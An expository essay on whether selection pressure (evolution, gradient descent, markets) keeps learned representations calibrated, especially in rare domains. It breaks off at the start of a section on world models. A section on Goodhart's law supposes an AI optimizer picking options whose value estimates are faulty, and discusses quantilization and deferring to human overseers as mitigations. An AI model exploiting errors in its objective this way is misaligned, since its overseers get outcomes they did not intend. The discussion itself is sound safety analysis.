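# Whether selection pressure keeps learned representations calibrated to the environment

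## What it means for selection to keep a representation calibrated

An animal, a neural network and a trading firm each act on an internal representation of their environment, and each faces a process that rewards what works. A system that misjudges its environment acts badly and so scores badly, and selection eventually changes or replaces systems that score badly. The systems that remain after a long period of selection should therefore judge their environment roughly correctly. Versions of this argument appear in philosophy, evolutionary biology and machine learning. The disagreement is about how widely it applies, and in particular whether it covers situations that a system rarely meets, can misjudge with little effect on its score, or avoids.

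A representation is an internal state that stands for a system's situation and on which the system's predictions or actions depend. A mouse's alarm at a moving shadow would count, and so would the pattern of activity in a language model that determines its next word. Selection pressure means any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well and removes or weakens what scores badly. Natural selection does this to populations over generations. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, does it to a single system by shifting each of its adjustable numbers (parameters) slightly in the direction that lowers a measured error. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, and competition between firms for revenue are also forms of selection pressure.

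Not everyone would put gradient descent on that list. The online essay *Optimisation* does, alongside bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, but a commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of variants and culls nothing. Another commenter replied that it can count as choosing among all the small steps available at each moment, with little or no foresight, much like natural selection. This disagreement matters little for the argument about accuracy, which only requires that a poor score changes the system. The processes do differ in speed and precision, and those differences matter a good deal for rare situations.

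### From Locke and Quine to world models

The idea that we should expect our faculties to be accurate only about what matters for staying alive predates Darwin's theory of natural selection. In a 1690 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, John Locke wrote that human faculties are suited to our preservation and the uses of life, not to the full extent of what exists. He thought they serve well enough if they give us notice of what is convenient or inconvenient to us.

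The best-known statement is in W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969), which observes that every reasonable expectation depends on a sense of which circumstances resemble each other. Quine asked why that sense, which is partly inborn, should fit the way nature sorts things. In a passage reprinted on the web page *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he answered that natural selection presumably produced the fit, so far as it exists and gives us reasonable success in prediction. He added a remark that later writers quote: "Creatures inveterately wrong in their inductions have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they can breed. This claim is modest because "inveterately" limits it to creatures that are wrong all the time, which leaves open what happens to those that are wrong now and then.

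Later philosophers made stronger claims. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) collects several, including Daniel Dennett's 1987 statement that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs are true. Jerry Fodor made a similar claim about the elements of logic.

A more recent version, the online essay *Convergence Towards World-Models*, covers anything under selection, including networks under gradient descent, species under evolution and corporations under market forces. It starts with a system that knows nothing, tries rules of the form "on observing this, do that" and receives a score. To improve, the system or its trainer needs a way to work out which rules contributed to the score. This requires connecting observations, actions and results, which builds information about the environment's causal structure into the system. The farther the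 source of the score is from the system's actions, the more intervening causes affect which action is right, and a system that models those causes has many more rules available to it. The essay concludes that such systems tend towards learning every regularity they can.

The first part of this reasoning is stronger than the conclusion. Feedback that improves behaviour must carry some information about the environment, but modelling takes resources, and a system may stop when the benefit of further modelling no longer justifies them. Nanay points out that animals are finite and can represent only a very limited set of the properties of the things around them.

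*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) formalizes the claim by proving that, for certain families of tasks, an agent that on average falls only slightly short of the best possible performance must have a predictive internal state. Earlier results had shown that an agent can act optimally by keeping a running estimate of the hidden state of the world, but they left open whether it could do as well without one.

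### Calibration and structural accuracy

A representation can be accurate in two senses. Statistical calibration means that a system's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Structural accuracy is how well a representation preserves the environment's real distinctions and the probabilities that one state leads to another.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, even without looking at the sky. Suppose also that a weather front is near on half of all days, and that the chance of rain is 55% on those days and 5% on the rest. A second forecaster who tells the two kinds of day apart and gives the correct probability for each is also perfectly calibrated. Of the two, only the second has a representation that captures any of the weather's structure. A third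 forecaster who says 90% on front days and 20% on the rest also distinguishes the two kinds of day, but is miscalibrated because both probabilities are too high.

The measure used for selection matters a great deal, because checking calibration alone cannot distinguish the first two forecasters, whereas penalizing each forecast can. Under squared error (the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0), the constant forecaster's average daily penalty is 0.21 and the discriminating forecaster's is about 0.15.

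Overall calibration can also hide a large local error. If a system is wrong by 50 percentage points in a domain that makes up one case in 100,000, its average forecast moves by 0.0005 of a percentage point, which no ordinary check would detect.

For structural accuracy, the natural guess is that selection preserves the distinctions that affect success. Dalla Riva develops a mathematical theory of this for agents that use one fixed encoding across many tasks. The best encodings separate two states of the world if some task the agent faces depends on the difference. They can drop a distinction that has no effect on fitness across all the tasks taken together. On this account, a representation should be faithful in some places and blurred in others, depending on the agent's tasks.

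### Scoring predictions and scoring actions

Some selection processes score a system's predictions. The standard example is training a language model on text, where the system assigns probabilities to possible next words and the penalty depends directly on those probabilities. Squared error and the usual penalty for language models are both proper losses, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the system reports the true probability. Other processes, such as natural selection and plain reinforcement learning, score only the results of actions. They penalize an error in the representation only if it makes the system's actions worse.

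The oldest objection to Quine's line of thought rests on this gap. Stephen Stich argued that natural selection often favours caution over truth, and Nanay illustrates the argument with two mice. Mouse A runs from anything that approaches, so its cat alarm is nearly always false, but cats hardly ever catch it. Mouse B runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. Its alarm is right more often, but it doesn't run from a cat without whiskers, which can then catch it.

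Dennett replied that circumstances which favour false beliefs are rare. Nanay doubts this and instead separates two kinds of reliability, a distinction he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. A belief-forming mechanism has high Cartesian reliability if a belief, once formed, is probably true. It has high Jamesian reliability if a fact, when it obtains, probably produces the belief. Mouse A has high Jamesian reliability and very low Cartesian reliability. The two trade off, and the environment determines which is more useful. Scarce food favours an animal that misses none of it, while abundant food mixed with poisonous lookalikes favours one that makes few false identifications. Calibration belongs with Cartesian reliability, since both concern how often the world matches what the system already represents.

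The mouse example, though, conflates an estimate with the threshold for acting on it. Suppose that running lowers a mouse's fitness by 1 unit and staying put when a cat comes lowers it by 100. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a cat is above 1%. If a moving shadow means a cat 2% of the time, a mouse with an exactly correct estimate runs from every shadow, just as mouse A does. So does a mouse whose estimate is 90%. Because the two behave identically, natural selection can't favour one over the other. A squared-error penalty on the estimate would distinguish them, since the average penalty per shadow would be about 0.02 for the mouse at 2% and 0.79 for the mouse at 90%. We therefore can't tell whether an animal's representation is accurate from its jumpy behaviour alone or from its survival.

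Selection on results also acts on combinations of beliefs, not on each belief separately. In another of Nanay's examples, an animal mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger but also believes that tigers are delicious, so it eats the cake and does well. Because the two errors cancel, neither harms the animal in this case.

Selection leaves less room for error when an estimate is used for more tasks. If the mouse's estimate also decides whether to abandon the nest, which is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%, the mouse that puts the risk at 90% starts to lose out. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the more general intuition that an agent able to keep control of an outcome through many different disturbances must have learned something about how the world produces it. Representations that guide movement also leave little room for error. To pick up an apple, an animal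 has to represent where the apple is relative to its own body, how wide a grip it needs and how much force the weight will take, and an error in any of these immediately spoils the action. Nanay concludes that selection does favour reliable mechanisms for these representations, although he denies that it does so for representations in general.

Many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, so selection on behaviour may not shape a system's internal structure at all. In *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015) accept that selection for a fixed behaviour will favour whichever arrangement takes the fewest resources to run, which may have no parts that correspond to parts of the environment. But they argue that when the environment changes, selection for the ability to learn indirectly favours structure that matches it. They picture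 the correct responses to all possible stimuli as an image. One system composes the image from four square tiles and another from three overlapping shapes that match the environment's components, and their responses are identical. When those components shift, the second system only has to slide its shapes, while the first has to cut its tiles apart. Arnold and colleagues do not claim this selection always produces matching structure, since the burden of the extra machinery can outweigh the gain in learning.

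### How fast an error shrinks

Even when selection directly penalizes an inaccurate prediction, correcting it takes time. It can take a very long time in a rare domain, meaning a set of situations that makes up a very small share of what the system encounters during selection.

Suppose a system forecasts events in many domains, with a separate parameter θ for the probability it states in each. It meets one situation at each step, and a fraction q of these situations belong to the domain of interest. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The penalty is (θ − y)², which has slope 2(θ − y), so gradient descent with step size η replaces θ with θ − 2η(θ − y).

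If the true probability in the domain is p, the error is e = θ − p. Outcomes average out at p, so each encounter multiplies the error, on average, by 1 − 2η. Steps that the system spends in other domains leave it unchanged. Over all steps the average factor is 1 − 2ηq, and after n steps the expected error is e(1 − 2ηq)ⁿ, which is very nearly e·exp(−2ηqn). It has halved when

n ≈ ln 2 / (2ηq).

With η = 0.01, the error halves in about 350 steps for a domain with q = 0.1 and in about 3.5 million for one with q = 0.00001. Both need around 35 encounters, and the step counts differ only because the second domain comes up less often. Reducing an error from 40 percentage points to 5 takes three halvings, which is more than 10 million steps in the rare domain, and training may well end before then.

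Environments also change, so a representation that was once accurate needs continued correction. If p drifts by one hundred-millionth per step, the error settles at the drift per step divided by 2ηq, where correction balances drift. That error is a negligible 0.000005 in the common domain and 0.05 in the rare one.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. If stakes s multiply the penalty in a domain, the average correction per step becomes 2ηqs·e and the half-life ln 2 / (2ηqs). The pressure to correct an error thus grows with the frequency of the domain, the stakes and the size of the error. With this step size, stakes 10,000 times higher do not make up for a domain being 10,000 times rarer, although the formula implies they would. A single encounter would multiply the error by 1 − 200 and throw the estimate far past the truth on the other side. Even at stakes of 50, the estimate jumps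 to the latest outcome, 0 or 1, and the first encounter still takes 100,000 steps on average.

Selection pressure depends on the size of the remaining error, so it fades as a representation becomes good enough. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes a version of this in systems that select among rules. A rule that tracks a good proxy for the real source of reward gains weight early. A better rule that arrives later adds so little to the score that it never displaces the first.

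In natural selection, a weak pressure may have no effect, because chance also affects who breeds. The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* treats selection as a noisy communication channel from environment to population. Spreading a new gene variant from 1 in 1,000 to the whole population takes −ln(0.001), or about 6.9 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). A generation can gain at most ½ ln(1 + SNR), where SNR, the ratio of signal to noise, depends on the effective size of the population. An error that harms its bearers only slightly, once in many lifetimes, gives a very weak signal.

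The calculation treats q as fixed, but an agent partly chooses what it encounters. An animal that mistakes an edible fruit for a poisonous one never eats it, so q for that error is zero and the error's half-life is infinite.

It also gives every domain its own parameter, whereas real networks share parameters between domains. Suppose one θ serves both the common domain and the rare one. If the true probability is the same in both, experience in the common domain also corrects the prediction for the rare one, in hundreds of steps instead of millions. If the true probability is 70% in the common domain and 20% in the rare one, gradient descent pulls θ to about 69.995%, and a system that began with the right answer for the rare domain loses it just as quickly. Real networks fall somewhere between full sharing and none, and only experiments on trained networks can show whether sharing helps or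 harms in a given rare case.

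## Theory of selection for accurate prediction

The half-life calculation assumed that a penalty pulls each forecast towards the true probability and that the system can move freely in that direction. Computer scientists have since worked out what a penalty guarantees when the system can move only part of the way. Economists and biologists have studied competitors whose beliefs stay fixed, so that selection changes only how much wealth each competitor has or how much of the population it makes up.

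### Why a proper loss rewards the true probability

Take an event with true probability p and a forecaster who states the probability v. The expected squared error is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (v − p)².

The first term comes from chance in the event itself, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is zero only when v = p, so the forecaster scores best by stating the true probability.

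The usual penalty for language models, log loss (or cross-entropy), is −ln v when the event happens and −ln(1 − v) when it doesn't. Its expected value also has a part that no forecast can reduce. The rest is the relative entropy of the forecast to the truth,

D = p ln(p/v) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − v)),

measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when v = p.

Some penalties that seem natural fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between v and the outcome (1 or 0), its expected value is p + v(1 − 2p). When p is below 1/2, this grows with v, so the best-scoring forecast is zero. A system trained on this penalty would learn to treat every unlikely danger as impossible.

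The true probabilities minimize the expected value of every proper loss, but proper losses differ greatly in how much they penalize errors on rare events. Forecasting 60% heads for a fair coin adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, while forecasting 0.0001 for an event of probability 0.001 adds 0.00000081, a ratio of more than 12,000. Under log loss, the same two mistakes add 0.020 and 0.0014, a ratio of about 15.

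### Calibration without the best possible forecast

A real system searches only a limited family of forecasting rules, such as networks of one design, and usually stops short of the best rule in that family. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed that training with a proper loss under these limits does not guarantee calibration, and identified conditions under which it does produce it. Many practitioners assume that a proper loss is enough. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, makes that claim for logistic regression, a method that fits an S-shaped probability curve to data.

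Their answer uses post-processing, a fixed rule that replaces each predicted probability with another without looking at the case again. Their Claim 2.1 is that, for any strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction is the true probability), a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss.

The proof groups cases by the probability the predictor assigns them. If the predictor is calibrated, 40% of the cases assigned 40% turn out positive, and a proper loss on those cases is lowest at a forecast of 40%, so changing the forecast can't lower it. The same holds for every other probability the predictor uses. If instead only 25% of the cases assigned 40% turn out positive, replacing 40% with 25% lowers the loss.

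The weather forecaster from the previous section who gave 90% on front days and 20% on other days fails this condition, because changing those numbers to 55% and 5% lowers the average squared error by 0.0725. The one who gave 30% every day passes, because post-processing could only replace 30% with another constant, which would score worse. Calibration therefore requires only a kind of local optimum, in which post-processing the forecasts can't improve their score.

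A decision tree sorts cases into bins and gives each bin a probability, so it can carry out any post-processing by changing those probabilities. A neural network can't easily lower forecasts of 40% to 25% while leaving forecasts of 41% unchanged. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only adjustments that add to each forecast v an amount h(v), where h(v) never changes by more than v does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such adjustment can achieve.

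They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error. Writing f for the forecast and y for the outcome, this is the largest average value of (y − f)·h(f) over all gentle functions h with values between −1 and 1. It measures how well the forecast itself predicts the direction of its own error, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Their theorem is that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

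Both halves follow from expanding the squared error. Adding h to the forecasts lowers the squared error by twice the average of (y − f)·h, minus the average of h². The average of h² is never negative, so the reduction is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other half, if c is the average of (y − f)·h for some h, then adding only c·h to the forecasts lowers the squared error by at least 2c² − c² = c².

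Because of the square, a small gap can accompany a much larger calibration error. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, but correcting the forecast would reduce the squared error by only 0.01. To guarantee a calibration error below 0.01, the gap has to be below 0.0001.

For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result with adjustments to the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network usually computes just before converting its output to a probability. They adjust the log-odds because log loss becomes extreme near 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the true probability is 10% for half the cases and 90% for the other half, and the predictor gives almost 0% and almost 100%, respectively. As the forecasts get closer to 0% and 100%, the smooth calibration error only approaches 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit.

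Logistic regression can be miscalibrated even in a very simple setting. In another of their examples, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a single smooth curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss reaches about 81% at x = 1, so just below that point it gives roughly 81% to cases that are positive half the time. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but the sloped curve has a lower log loss because it separates positives from negatives better. Post-processing would improve the predictions further, but the result would no longer be an S-curve, so logistic regression can't produce it.

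Deep networks can express such corrections with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that many modern networks are well calibrated without special treatment because further training or an added layer would probably have found any simple adjustment that still helped. They prove a version of this for training that minimizes squared error plus a complexity penalty. If every gentle adjustment raises the penalty by at most λ, the resulting predictor's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. For ordinary gradient descent, they offer only the intuition. Later work extends the condition to language models.

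The loss in these theorems is also the loss over all the cases a system could meet, not only those in its training data. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly, which lowered their loss on the training images but not on new ones, and they were poorly calibrated. Training on massive datasets brings the training loss much closer to the loss on new cases. Even a massive dataset, though, may contain only a few examples from a rare domain.

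### Calibration within subgroups

A predictor of loan repayment can be calibrated over all applicants while underestimating repayment in one town and overestimating it in another. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap. They were concerned with discrimination, but the requirement can also apply to rare domains, since these are subgroups too.

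The multicalibration algorithm finds a subgroup on which the predictor is miscalibrated, corrects the predictions there and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error, so multicalibration need not make predictions worse overall. However, the corrections make the predictor more complicated, and the algorithm needs enough data to detect each error.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculated how much data that takes. Their definition covers only subgroups that make up at least a share q of the population. Within each of these, it covers only ranges of forecasts that contain at least a share ψ of the subgroup. To ensure that the calibration error in a sample is within ε of the true error for all of these at once, the number of examples needed grows as

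1/(ε²qψ),

apart from constants and logarithms. The reason is that only a share qψ of the examples say anything about the smallest combination of subgroup and range. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on q, so a better analysis can't remove the problem.

For an accuracy of 5 percentage points and ranges that hold a tenth of a subgroup, the expression gives 40,000 examples for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data and 400 million for one that makes up 1 case in 100,000. The original method's bound grew faster, as 1/q to the power 1.5, which would have made the second figure a million times the first.

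Even this much data only makes the measured error reliable, and the error may still be large. Shabat and colleagues give the example of a family that contains every possible predictor. It always includes one that matches the sample perfectly but may be badly wrong on everything else.

Ordinary loss minimization can also produce multicalibration. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimizing squared error over networks of n nodes gives approximate multicalibration for all subgroups that a smaller network of k nodes can identify, except at a limited number of sizes n. Such a network's predictions can still be far from the true probabilities in every individual case.

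If a network's forecasts are miscalibrated in a subgroup that a small network can identify, attaching the small network to correct those forecasts adds about k nodes and lowers the squared error. If the original network was already about the best of its size, then k more nodes reduce the lowest achievable error by more than a negligible amount. That can't happen at many sizes, because the lowest achievable squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. So at most sizes, a network that is about the best of its size has no such subgroup.

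The guarantee limits the product of a subgroup's average error and its share of the data. If that product is at most 0.01, the average error is at most 2 percentage points in a subgroup with half the data and at most 10 points in one with a tenth. For a subgroup with 1% of the data or less, the limit is at least 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the error.

A tighter bound would help, but training would still have to bring the loss extremely close to its minimum. Correcting an average error of g in a subgroup with share q lowers the overall squared error by qg², which is only 0.0000025 for an error of 50 percentage points in 1 case out of 100,000. A network whose loss is 0.00001 above the best possible for its size could contain four such errors, and perhaps no one would call it badly trained. The theorem also covers only networks that reach near-minimal loss, however they are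 trained, and Błasiok and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent does so.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

When competitors have fixed beliefs, selection can still make the average belief more accurate by giving more weight to some competitors than to others. The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, describes how the weights change. In each generation,

new share of a type = old share × its fitness ÷ average fitness.

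Bayes' rule, which describes how a reasoner should update on evidence, has the same form:

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observations if that hypothesis is true. Suppose a population has equal numbers of two types of plant, one suited to a world where 80% of years are wet and the other to a world where 20% are. If each type's fitness in a given year is proportional to how often that year's weather occurs in the world it suits, one wet year changes their shares to 80% and 20%, and a second changes them to about 94% and 6%. A Bayesian who began by thinking it equally likely that 80% or 20% of years are wet would reach the same numbers after seeing the same two years.

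Harper set out the correspondence term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), while *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits the idea to Shalizi. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, use it to calculate which type wins in the long run. If a type's fitness in each state of the environment is a payoff factor times the probability that the type assigns to that state, its average growth rate is

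ln(payoff factor) − entropy of the environment − D,

where D is the relative entropy of the type's probabilities to the true ones. The first two terms are the same for every type. Differences in growth therefore come entirely from D, and the type closest to the truth takes over.

This is the most direct mathematical support for the idea that selection produces accurate representations. But the probability assigned to a state may exist only in the equations. In an example from Bettencourt and colleagues, individuals do one of two tasks, and each task has a payoff of 2 in the environmental state it suits and 0.5 in the other. Dividing by 2.5 turns these payoffs into probabilities of 80% and 20%. An organism that always does the first task thus counts as believing that the first state occurs 80% of the time, even if it has no internal representation of its environment. If none of the competing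 types has the right probabilities, selection settles on the type with the nearest ones, so the first task beats the second whenever the first state is more common, whether it occurs 55% or 95% of the time.

Fitness can also depend on what the rest of the population does, and then the comparison with evidence fails. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) notes that an ordinary likelihood has no such dependence. For example, drivers do well when they keep to the same side of the road as most others. Selection removes the minority, whichever side they keep to, but the majority isn't more accurate about anything that was true beforehand. Mutation, sexual recombination and chance in small populations also change the result, so the exact match holds for large populations of asexual types under selection alone.

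### Which traders survive

Economists have asked the same question about markets. If accurate traders win money from inaccurate ones, the accurate traders should end up with most of the wealth, and prices should come to reflect their beliefs. This idea, called the market selection hypothesis, became an important argument that financial markets are efficient.

Selection for accurate prediction works most simply in a complete market, where traders can bet separately on every possible state of the world. Suppose each trader divides their wealth among the states in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. When one state occurs, those who bet on it share the pot in proportion to their stakes on it. The ratio between two traders' wealth is then multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that state. *Selection As Noisy Channel* identifies this as the same reweighting that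 natural selection performs. Averaged over time, the logarithm of the wealth ratio changes by the difference between the two traders' relative entropies to the true probabilities. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that if one trader's relative entropy is lower than all the others', that trader's share of the wealth tends to 1.

A trader's total log loss determines their wealth, just as total log loss on text determines how training changes a language model. The main difference is that a market needs some trader to start with the right belief, whereas gradient descent can move a belief towards the truth.

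Real traders don't have to bet in proportion to their beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. A gambler who correctly believes a biased coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, but bets all his money on heads at each toss, will soon be bankrupt, while a cautious gambler with a worse estimate may still be solvent.

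Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that accuracy matters more when traders also choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders (those who discount the future at the same rate), accurate predictors become the most prosperous and drive out inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalized this result. In a complete market that reaches an efficient allocation, only patience and beliefs determine whether a trader survives. Attitudes to risk have no effect on survival, whereas the gambler's recklessness was the deciding factor under a fixed savings rule.

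In incomplete markets, by contrast, Blume and Easley show that selection for accurate beliefs can fail and that traders' payoff functions can matter for survival. If no contract pays out on a particular kind of disaster, for example, two traders who disagree about its probability may have no way to bet on it, so their disagreement moves no money between them. An inaccurate trader might even gain from an error, for instance by saving more out of unfounded fear. Markets are most likely to lack contracts for rare and unfamiliar events.

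In complete markets, all else equal, selection favours Bayesian learners whose initial hypotheses include the truth, and among these it favours the ones with fewer unknown quantities to learn. A learner who considers many possibilities predicts less accurately while learning, and can lose to one who happened to begin with a narrower set that included the truth.

Selection can also make the market as a whole less accurate. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, point out that when only the most accurate trader survives, the market loses any benefit from opposite errors cancelling out. If two equally rich traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the chance of heads is 40% while the other believes it is 61%, their average belief is nearly right. The first trader's belief is slightly closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.0204 nats against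 0.0248, so that trader eventually holds all the wealth. The market price then moves from about 50% to 40%.

### A bet on a rare event

The relative entropies also show how long selection takes. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet in each period on whether an event happens, dividing their wealth in proportion to their beliefs. The event's true probability is 0.001. One trader has this right, while the other believes it is 0.0001.

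When the event happens, the accurate trader gains ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, on the rival. When it doesn't, the rival gains ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 0.0009 nats. On average the accurate trader gains

0.001 × 2.30 − 0.999 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0014 nats

per period. A lead of one nat, which means having e ≈ 2.7 times the rival's wealth, therefore takes about 710 periods on average. The table compares this with two other mistakes.

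| True probability | Rival's belief | Average gain of the accurate trader per period | Periods for a lead of one factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0204 nats | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0067 nats | 148 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 nats | about 710 |

Overestimating the event tenfold thus causes nearly five times the loss of underestimating it tenfold. A trader who exaggerates a rare danger gets steady feedback by losing a little in every quiet period, while one who neglects the danger gets no correction until it happens.

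The process is also more uneven than the average suggests. The rival gains on the accurate trader in every period without the event, and after 700 such periods has about 1.9 times the accurate trader's wealth. The chance of 700 periods passing without an event is about one half. One event puts the accurate trader well ahead, and the rival would need about 2,560 periods without an event to cancel that gain. By contrast, every toss in the coin example provides feedback, and the accurate trader has only about a 28% chance of being behind after 49 tosses.

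Any process that compares competitors over a shorter time will usually favour the less accurate one. If a firm reviews the two traders after 100 periods and dismisses the poorer, it dismisses the accurate trader about nine times out of ten. In those cases, the rival is ahead only because it underestimated the chance of an event that has not yet happened.

Small differences unrelated to accuracy can also outweigh the advantage. Suppose both traders spend part of their wealth each period and save a fraction equal to their discount factor, as people with logarithmic utility do. If the accurate trader's discount factor is 0.14% lower, the extra spending cancels the average gain of 0.0014 nats. A similar difference would hardly matter in the coin example, where the gain is about 15 times as large.

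In a breeding population, chance deaths and births add more noise. According to *Selection As Noisy Channel*, selection can't distinguish a fitness advantage s from this noise when the effective population size multiplied by s is well below 1. Selection would therefore miss an advantage of 0.0014 per generation in a population whose effective size is well below 700, even if the event arrived exactly on schedule.

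### Calibrated estimates and extreme choices

We have assumed so far that cases from each domain occur at a fixed rate. A system changes that rate when it chooses, from many options, the ones it estimates most highly, because these may be unlike anything it has learned from.

This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. The online essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* responds to Stuart Armstrong's proposal that an AI system could avoid the problem by staying uncertain among many possible goals instead of committing to one. The essay argues that calibration helps with one version of the problem but does little about another.

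Calibration helps with one version of Goodhart's law, regressional Goodhart, which comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds independent noise with the same distribution. The option with the highest estimate will have an estimate of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3 on average, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose noise happened to be positive. A calibrated learner has learned to halve the estimates to correct for this.

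Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this correction. If none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true, its estimates can stay biased however much evidence it collects. The essay therefore calls for calibrated learning, in which a system corrects any bias that depends on the size of its estimates, whatever hypotheses it started with.

One commenter asked why overestimation matters if the highest-scoring option is still the best. A correction that keeps the options in the same order doesn't change the final choice, but it can affect earlier decisions, such as how much to pay to keep a set of options open. A correction can also change the order. In an example from the replies, options with estimates above 0.99 are worth only 0.5 on average, so after a learner corrects for this, the top options will have estimates of around 0.989.

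The other version, extremal Goodhart, concerns values that the learner has rarely or never encountered. In the bell-curve example, suppose one option in a million has a faulty estimate of 10 and a true value of 0. A learner that checks 10,000 options has about a 1% chance of encountering a faulty option. Its halving rule works for the others, and the faults change its average error by only about 0.000005. But a search through 10 million options will include about ten faulty ones, and it will almost certainly choose one of them, expecting a value of 5 and getting 0.

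The bounds of Shabat and colleagues also show this weakness. They cover only ranges of forecasts that contain at least a certain share of cases, and the very highest estimates are by definition a tiny share. Multicalibration over ordinary cases therefore gives little protection in the cases that a strong optimizer selects.

The commenter who had asked why overestimation matters was more hopeful, arguing that a well-calibrated system would recognize an option as unfamiliar, widen its range of uncertainty and ask a human overseer for information. It would mostly prefer familiar plans, since those look good under many different interpretations of its past experience. The person who replied accepted this for moderately capable systems but doubted that it would hold under strong optimization. There are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and their scores vary more across the system's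 hypotheses. Some unfamiliar plan may therefore have a very high average score despite terrible scores under a few plausible hypotheses. Asking for more information also stops being worthwhile at some point.

The exchange also distinguishes two abilities that people often call calibration. In calibrated learning, a system corrects consistent over- or underconfidence once enough cases have revealed it. In "knows-what-it-knows" learning, a system must make no claim where it has too little evidence to identify the right answer. The hopeful commenter's system needs the second ability, which good calibration on past cases doesn't provide.

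The replies also discuss quantilization, which limits the optimization instead of improving the estimates. The system starts with a distribution of ordinary actions and picks at random from, say, the top 1% by estimated value. In the faulty-estimate example, it picks a faulty option only about once in 10,000 choices. The average true value is about 1.9, compared with almost 0 for the search through 10 million options. The method works only if the ordinary actions are mostly harmless and nothing else pushes the system into unfamiliar situations.

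## Theory of selection for achieving goals

When selection depends only on results, a wrong estimate can survive as long as it leads to the right actions, but an estimate that guides more tasks has less room for error. Several theorems show how much a system must represent correctly if it succeeds across a range of goals.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature.

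Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than this. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. This policy counts as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state. For example, if one valve setting keeps a tank's water level steadiest, a valve fixed at that setting would count as a model of the tank.

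Representation theorems in decision theory have a similar gap. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that one might even fit beliefs and desires to an agent that acts completely at random.

### How choices reveal probabilities

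Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve and derive what it must have learned about its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates P̂ of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong any estimate can be. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes learned simulators and video generators among its meanings.

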